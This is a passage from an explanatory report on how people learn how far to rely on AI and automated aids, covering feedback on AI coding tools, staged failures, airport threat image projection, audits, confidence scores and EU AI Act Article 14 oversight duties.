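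Within each task, Biswas and colleagues compared the changes people made to their estimates with the changes they should have made according to the Bayesian formula. The slope relating the two would be 1 if they matched and 0 if they were unrelated. It was 0.494, so people seemed to learn about half as much from each outcome as they should have.

A few months later, the same researchers reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). They found that people gave exactly the same estimate as before in 67.3% of the 7,200 trials. Without those trials, the slope rose to 0.949.

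Excluding unchanged estimates raises the slope because each one counts as a response of zero. If the formula had called for equally large changes in trials where people changed their estimates and trials where they didn't, the overall slope would have been only 0.31, about a third of 0.949. It was higher because people were more likely to change their estimates after a surprising outcome, when the formula also called for a larger change.

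Leaving out the zeros can by itself make people look more responsive than they are, because it keeps only the trials with a visible response. The 0.949 therefore doesn't mean that people are nearly perfect learners who sometimes fail to pay attention. Suppose someone watches the assistant fail four times. The formula calls for a drop of about 6 points each time, but the person's belief falls by only 3 each time, and they report it to the nearest ten.

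| Failures seen | Person's belief | Reported estimate | Change in report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | – |
| 1 | 77 | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 74 | 70 | −10 |
| 3 | 71 | 70 | 0 |
| 4 | 68 | 70 | 0 |

This person learned something every time, at half the rate the formula gives, but three of the four reports show no learning and the one that changed shows too much. A reported estimate can therefore stay the same even when the person's belief has changed slightly. It can also stay the same because the person is tired of moving the slider or ignored the outcome, and these data don't show which explanation is correct.

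People who never changed an estimate saw outcomes just as surprising as everyone else's, so they were not simply keeping estimates that were already right. By the end of a task, their estimates were off by an average of about 30 percentage points, compared with 21 for people who had changed theirs at least once.

Reliance should be judged by whether people handed over the right decisions. In the original analysis, Biswas and colleagues found that people were more likely to let the assistant answer when they expected more from it. The role of self-confidence is less clear. They report in the abstract that confident people delegated less even when their expectations of the AI were the same, but in the introduction they report that self-confidence made no difference once the analysis accounted for those expectations.

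The later analysis provides little evidence about delegation. People changed their estimates in 33% of trials where they answered for themselves and 30% of trials where they let the assistant answer. Someone could stop using the assistant for grammar without changing their estimate, but Biswas and colleagues did not test whether people who kept the same estimate also kept delegating as before.

### Software that passes its tests

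Programmers get much faster feedback on AI advice than most people do. They can run code within seconds of receiving it, and automated tests, which compare a program's results with the expected ones, will often show whether it works. Programmers can therefore discover that a suggestion was wrong without knowing the answer in advance.

But tests check only the cases somebody thought to include. Suppose an AI writes 100 changes to a program, 30 of them faulty, and the tests catch 60% of the faulty changes. The programmer sees 18 failures and 82 passes, and may conclude that the AI is right 82% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. About one in seven of the changes that passed is faulty. If the AI's errors then become subtler and the tests catch only 30% of them, the programmer sees 91 passes, so the AI seems to have improved even though it makes as many errors as before. The automatic tracker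 with the large ellipse had the same problem.

Tests also can't show whether using AI saved any time. To learn that, a programmer would have to do the same task twice, with and without AI, and the second attempt would benefit from the first.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared developers' estimates of how AI affected their speed with its measured effect in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer when they could use it.

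These developers got plenty of feedback on their code but still misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. They could see whether each change worked, but not how long it would have taken them without AI. The trial was small and tested early-2025 tools on people who already knew their projects very well, so the slowdown may not apply to other programmers or newer tools. Their misjudgment is harder to dismiss, because it barely shrank after months of experience.

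METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though both results were consistent with no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved. Many developers did not want to work without AI, so some refused to take part and others withheld the tasks they most wanted its help with.

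Developers who never work without AI also have no direct way to find out how much time it saves them, like the operator who never tries manual control. Their belief that AI makes them faster may well have become true since early 2025, but if so, it was because the tools improved, not because the developers learned from their results.

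## How can feedback be supplied where outcomes are late, rare or hidden?

Developers could find out how much time AI saves them by doing a few randomly chosen tasks without it, but those tasks might take longer. Other ways of supplying missing feedback also require someone to do extra work, or risk a worse result, to produce an outcome that ordinary work doesn't provide. Which method is worth the extra work or risk depends on why the outcome is missing.

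| Why people don't learn | Method | Main cost | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are too rare | Staged failures in training | Training time | People learn about only the kind of failure they practised |
| Failures are too rare | Test cases with known answers, slipped into real work | Interruptions | The test cases are too easy or look artificial |
| The right answer comes late | Sending the confirmed answer back to whoever made the decision | Linking records | Answers come back for only some cases, or after the system has changed |
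| Nobody sees what an unused system would have done | Recording its output in the background | Finding the right answers | The output doesn't show what would have happened next |
| Errors in accepted outputs go unnoticed | Independent checks of a random sample | Expert time | The checkers miss the same errors |
| People don't act on what they know | Prompts when their reliance looks wrong | Interruptions | The system misjudges itself or the person |
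| No outcome exists yet | Confidence scores | Testing the scores against known answers | The scores are wrong |

### Practising with failures

If an automated aid seldom fails, trainers can stage failures. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that it could fail. In training, it missed two of ten faults for half the students and none for the rest. The students recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter then told them how well they had done, so that nobody could overlook the aid's failures.

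In the test that followed, the aid missed two of 14 faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for another.

| | Practised with missed faults | Only received a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Students who overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Students who overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

By the second missed fault, the students who had only received a warning did almost as well as the others. They seem to have learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. Staged failures are therefore most useful where the first real one would have serious consequences. With only about ten students in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the gap between 80% and 18% is unlikely to be due to chance.

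The training didn't help students with the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of them accepted it, split almost evenly between the groups. The trained students had learned that the aid could miss a fault, but not that it could misdiagnose one. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't check more often when the aid reported no fault. Training therefore needs to include every kind of failure that matters.

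Checking the readings isn't always enough to catch an aid's mistake. A fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings that would have proved it wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, suggest that people who make such errors may discount readings that contradict the aid, or look at them without taking them in. As well as showing trainees that the aid can fail, trainers can ask them to explain what the readings mean.

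Manzey and colleagues also found that failures affect people more strongly than good experiences do, so a few staged failures may offset a long record of success. They compare the 75% who accepted a wrong diagnosis in this experiment with 21% in another 2008 experiment from their laboratory, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey. In both, people who accepted wrong diagnoses tended to check less, and people who had never seen the aid fail checked least. But the two experiments differed in more than their training, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of training.

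The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by contrast, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The results are compatible if training reduces some errors without eliminating them.

Staged failures can also mislead people about how often an aid fails. The students saw it miss one fault in five. If a real aid missed one in 1,000, trainees who expected the same rate as in practice would expect 200 times as many misses as actually occur, and might check far too much. Their expectation of failure would also fade as the aid kept succeeding. Under the Bayesian formula, someone who expects 80% reliability with S at 10 will expect 98% after 100 successes in a row. Trainers can avoid both problems by telling people the real failure rate, using practice to show what a failure looks like, and repeating the practice before people forget it.

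### Slipping test cases into real work

Airport screeners may inspect X-ray images of bags for years without seeing a bomb, so ordinary work can't show them whether they would notice one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray pictures of bombs, guns and knives to the images of real passengers' bags.

A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message then shows whether the threat was a projected one, as Hofer and Schwaninger describe in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. A message also appears if the screener misses a projected threat. After finding a projected threat, the screener inspects the same bag again without it, so the test does not replace the inspection of the real bag. If the screener raises an alarm when there was no projection, officers search the bag or test it for traces of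 explosives.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines added fictional threats to the X-ray images of 2.9% of bags. The study compared screeners' projection scores with their results in about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of those items. Screeners with higher projection scores also did better in the covert tests. For each standard deviation increase in projection score, the odds of passing were nearly 50% higher, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 85% instead of 79%.

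This shows that projected threats measure a real skill, but not that the feedback improves it. The average projection score rose over the four years. Screeners may have been learning from their mistakes, but they may also have become familiar with the stored pictures, and the airport had no comparable group working without projections.

Each screener also needs many test cases to learn much about their own performance. Someone who finds 80 of 100 projected threats could have a true detection rate from about 71% to 87%. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats per person were enough for a rough comparison between screeners, as long as the average score was below 90%. They estimated that a highly reliable comparison would take 481 on average, more than the 345 a typical screener saw in half a year.

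### Testing the person or testing the aid?

The machines in that study had no automated explosive detection, so screeners learned only about their own performance from the projections. To decide how far to rely on an aid, they also need to know how well the aid performs. CASRA (2021), a Swiss research centre, describes newer software that does provide an aid, by marking areas of an image that might contain explosives.

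Projected threats can teach screeners how far to trust such a system's marks only if the software marks projected bombs as often as real ones and misses the same kinds. If it marked every projected bomb, screeners would conclude that unmarked bags are safe. They would conclude that the marks are useless if the software analysed only the original bag and so never marked a projected bomb.

Projected threats also tend to be too easy to spot, though the effect is small overall. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 professional screeners inspect 600 images from their airport, with and without the projected item. In about one image in six, the item lay at an unnatural angle to the things around it, which made it easier to spot. The researchers estimate that without these flaws, screeners would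 miss 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%.

The choice of bag mattered more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out simple bags, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so the scores overstate how well screeners would detect a real attack. A screener who believes such a score may be overconfident and rely too little on an automated detector that outperforms them on cluttered bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting threats onto simple bags less often, which would also reduce the number of artificial-looking images.

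### Do test cases teach the right failure rate?

Inserted cases can teach people how often an aid misses a threat, but not how often real threats occur. Suppose an aid marks 90% of explosives and 5% of harmless bags. Suppose also that one bag in a million contains a real explosive, and that the machine adds a fake one to the images of 3% of bags.

| | With projected explosives | Real explosives only |
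|---|---|---|
| Share of explosives that the aid misses | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that a marked bag contains an explosive | 36% | 1 in 56,000 |
| Chance that an unmarked bag contains an explosive | 1 in 308 | 1 in 9.5 million |

Airports deliberately make threats seem more frequent by projecting images of them into X-rays of bags. People are worse at finding things that seldom appear, and feedback on the projected threats may keep screeners motivated. Missing a real bomb would also do so much harm that it makes sense to inspect unmarked bags as if one in 308 were dangerous.

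The same exaggeration could be harmful where mistakes have minor consequences. Suppose an accounts office plants errors in 3% of the invoices that an AI has processed, when the AI's own error rate is 0.1%. Staff who judge the AI by all the errors they find will check far more invoices than they need to. The office could prevent this by reporting planted and real errors separately. It would also have to remove every planted error afterwards, as the X-ray machine does when it shows the bag again without the projected item.

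Feedback on test cases can also create a false sense of safety. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in projections may assume a bag is harmless once they read that it contained no projection. Covert tests with real objects help prevent this by reminding screeners that a threat can be real, but the screeners in the analysis averaged only 2.5 covert tests each, compared with about 1,070 projections.

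### Returning confirmed diagnoses

In medicine, the outcome is often known, but it reaches someone other than the person who made the decision, or arrives too late. A radiologist decides whether a shadow on a scan looks like cancer. A pathologist may settle the question from a tissue sample weeks later, or another hospital may find the tumour after two years. If nobody tells the radiologist the result, he or she can't learn whether it was right to follow the AI's advice.

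A later diagnosis can show that a radiologist missed a cancer, but not whether they relied on the AI too much or too little. If the AI had marked the tumour, the radiologist relied on it too little. If the radiologist had suspected cancer but dropped the suspicion when the AI marked nothing, they relied on it too much. If both missed the tumour, the case gives no reason to trust either over the other. To tell these cases apart, the hospital must record what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI's output, which adds a step to every scan.

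The results that come back will also be a biased sample. Patients who seem healthy rarely have a biopsy, so results come back soonest for cases where someone suspected cancer. A hospital can find many of the missed cancers by following every patient for several years, but it may have replaced the AI by then. If it updates the software every six months, a diagnosis made two years later is evidence about a version four updates old.

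Individual radiologists would learn slowly even from prompt feedback. Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree on 4% of scans, and further tests soon settle half of those cases. The radiologist would then get 20 informative results for every 1,000 scans, but would need about 195, from nearly 10,000 scans, to clearly distinguish an AI that is right in 60% of disagreements from one that is right in 50%. A department that pooled its results would learn much sooner, but pooling could hide differences between its radiologists.

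Hindsight is another difficulty, because a tumour is easier to see once someone has pointed it out. A radiologist who looks back at a scan where the AI missed a tumour may think the mistake inexcusable, when most experts would have missed it too. A fairer review would mix the scan with healthy ones and ask colleagues who don't know the diagnosis to read them all.

Participants in the Tel Aviv inspection task and the conversations with language models saw each right answer within moments, while they still remembered the case. Their results don't show how a radiologist would respond to learning the outcome of a scan from last month. Airports already discuss the outcome of a covert test with the screeners involved, but Buser and colleagues did not measure whether those discussions helped.

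### Recording what an unused system would have done

People learn nothing about a system they don't use unless it runs in the background. Software can record the system's output for each case and hide it until the person has decided. This also preserves the person's unaided answer, which Guo and colleagues' measure of reliance requires.

To compare a person's accuracy with a system's, you need confirmed answers only for the cases where they disagree. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those cases can't change which of them is ahead. Suppose that over 300 two-choice cases a person is right 85% of the time and a system 92% of the time, with unrelated errors. They disagree in about 62 cases, and the system is right in about 41 of them. But someone who checks only disagreements will miss the three or four cases where both are wrong.

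This works well for a system that classifies things, since a tumour is there or not whatever the software's output, but less well for a controller. If an autopilot would have turned the wheel 5 degrees and the pilot turned it 10, the record doesn't show where the autopilot would have taken the aircraft. Engineers would need a simulator to estimate that, and the estimate would be only as good as the simulator's model of the aircraft. Similarly, if a manager turns down someone a hiring aid would have picked, the record doesn't show how that person would have done in the job.

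Hiding the output can be dangerous too. If a hospital runs a diagnostic AI in the background and the AI detects a tumour that the radiologist missed, the patient is worse off because nobody looked at the result. The hospital can avoid this by revealing the output after the radiologist has recorded an answer but before anyone acts on that answer.

### How many accepted outputs to check

Once people routinely accept an AI's output, its errors may never come to light. An organisation can find some of them by choosing accepted outputs at random and asking someone else to work out the right answer independently. If a share *p* of the outputs is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in *n* checks is:

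chance of finding an error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of accepted outputs are wrong, it takes 149 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the error rate gives roughly the number of checks needed to be fairly confident of finding at least one error. If an organisation finds no errors in 149 checks, it can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 2%, but the rate might still be 1%.

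Finding one error is also much easier than detecting a change in the error rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% between two periods, an organisation would need about 1,140 checks in each period.

These figures assume that the checkers catch every error. If they catch only 80%, 186 checks are needed instead of 149. Checkers catch fewer errors if they see the AI's answer first, because a plausible mistake that fooled the original user may fool them too. They should therefore work from the original material instead, although each check then takes more work.

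Organisations can find more errors with the same number of checks by checking doubtful cases more often, but they must then adjust the error rate they measure. Suppose that 10% of accepted outputs have low confidence scores and 11% of those are wrong, while only 1% of the others are wrong. The overall error rate is 2%. An organisation that checks 75 outputs of each kind will find about nine errors, compared with about three in a simple random sample of 150. Nine errors in 150 checks is 6%, three times the true rate. To get back to 2%, the organisation must weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all accepted outputs.

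The people who accepted the outputs have to see the results, or their reliance won't change. If ten people share the 149 checks equally, each has about a 26% chance of seeing an error in their own work. A person who hears only about their own checks will usually get a perfect report, which may increase their trust. Telling all ten about the errors found in everyone's work would give each a better idea of how often the AI fails and what its mistakes look like.

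### Prompts that respond to the person

Some people rely on a system too much or too little even when they have the information they need. An adaptive prompt interrupts them only when their reliance appears to be wrong. To do this, the system must estimate its chance of success in the current case and whether the person is about to rely on it.

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes several systems that use cues to correct how much people rely on a machine. Okamura and Yamada's 2020 framework gives people a cue when it detects that they expect too much or too little of the machine. The cues improved trust and team performance. A later system, Pred-RC, predicts what a person will do with and without a cue. If the machine is likely to succeed, Pred-RC shows the cue only when it would make the person more likely to rely on the machine.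 This reduced the number of cues while avoiding over-reliance and under-reliance. Fewer cues are better because watching for them adds to a person's workload.

Warmsley and colleagues asked people to work with an image classifier that was right 80% of the time. For each image, the classifier either requested help or declined it, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to take over. One version based its requests on the probability it calculated for its chosen label. The other used a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was right. Trust was about 40% higher with the second version and team performance about 5% better, although the classifiers were equally accurate.

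Both versions made requests, so the experiments show the value of accurate self-assessment but not whether making requests is better than making none. Each of the two rounds had only eight participants, recruited from the researchers' own company. Participants also saw the classifier's label after every image and a score that penalised misplaced reliance, so they did not lack outcome feedback.

The rule for requesting help in the first round could also reinforce bad habits. The classifier initially asked for help when its confidence was below 50%. It lowered this threshold by five percentage points each time a person ignored a request, and raised it by five each time a person took over without a request. Someone who over-relied on the classifier and ignored four requests would, all else being equal, lower the threshold to 30% and so receive fewer requests when they needed more. In the second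 round, the researchers replaced this rule with a model that predicted whether the person would help. That may prevent annoying requests, but the classifier may need help even when the person is unlikely to give it.

A request for help on a particular image is still more useful than the general warning in the University of Western Australia experiment, because the person then knows which answer to doubt.

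### Confidence scores in place of outcomes

Before people make a decision, a confidence score shows them how likely an answer is to be right. It could therefore replace some of what they would otherwise learn from outcomes, but only if it is accurate.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles. After answering each one alone, participants saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right in half the puzzles. A label counted as calibrated when right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence, and as miscalibrated when the reverse was true. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with calibrated labels, but by only 2 after advice with miscalibrated labels.

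People clearly used the labels. When the labels were miscalibrated, people were more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice, and much more likely to reject right advice that would have corrected a mistake. But the experiment can't show how much better people would do with a well-calibrated AI, because every participant saw both kinds of label from the same AI, on different puzzles and in a fixed order. Some of the difference may come from the puzzles. People gave up right answers for wrong advice least often when the label was medium rather than low, which is hard to explain by the labels alone.

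Fregosi and colleagues also apply the word "calibrated" to single answers, although calibration normally describes a large set of them. If an AI is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 90 are right, its confidence is perfectly calibrated. Under their definition, the ten wrong answers would still be miscalibrated because the AI was highly confident in them. A real AI with perfect calibration would therefore sometimes mislead people, and it probably couldn't deliver the full 20-point gain.

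Researchers often measure calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers × |accuracy − confidence|)

Suppose an AI gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 right, then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The first group is 80% accurate, 10 points below the AI's stated confidence, and the second is 60% accurate, which matches it. Weighted by each group's share of the answers, the calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 points.

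A low calibration error doesn't guarantee a useful score. The same AI gets 72 of its 100 answers right. If it reported 72% confidence every time, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could use the score to tell right answers from wrong ones. A useful score also has to differ between the two, as it did for the version of Warmsley and colleagues' classifier with the second network.

Developers need known outcomes to produce or test a confidence score, so these scores move the need for feedback from the user to the developer. That is usually more efficient, since a developer can test thousands of cases while a user might see a few dozen. But the scores can become inaccurate when the AI is used on new kinds of cases, and a user who never sees outcomes won't notice. An organisation can detect this through its random checks, by comparing the accuracy of the checked outputs with their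 confidence scores.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand the systems' capacities and limitations, interpret their output, and override or stop them. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* also requires providers to enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances, "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output, which is called automation bias.

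Article 14 doesn't require outcome feedback. A provider could use feedback to help overseers understand a system's limitations or detect unexpected performance, but might also try to comply by providing training materials and warnings. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. In the spacecraft experiment, most students who had only received a warning overlooked the first fault the automation missed. The provision on automation bias mentions only over-reliance, so it doesn't cover an overseer who rejects too much good advice.

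The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second person adds less protection if both people rely on the same output, and the 2010 review of complacency and bias found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

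Spain's AI supervisory agency goes somewhat further in a non-binding guide, which lists "forced error" among the measures for keeping overseers aware (AESIA, 2025). The term suggests inserting deliberate mistakes, much as airports project fake threats onto X-ray images of bags.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I.
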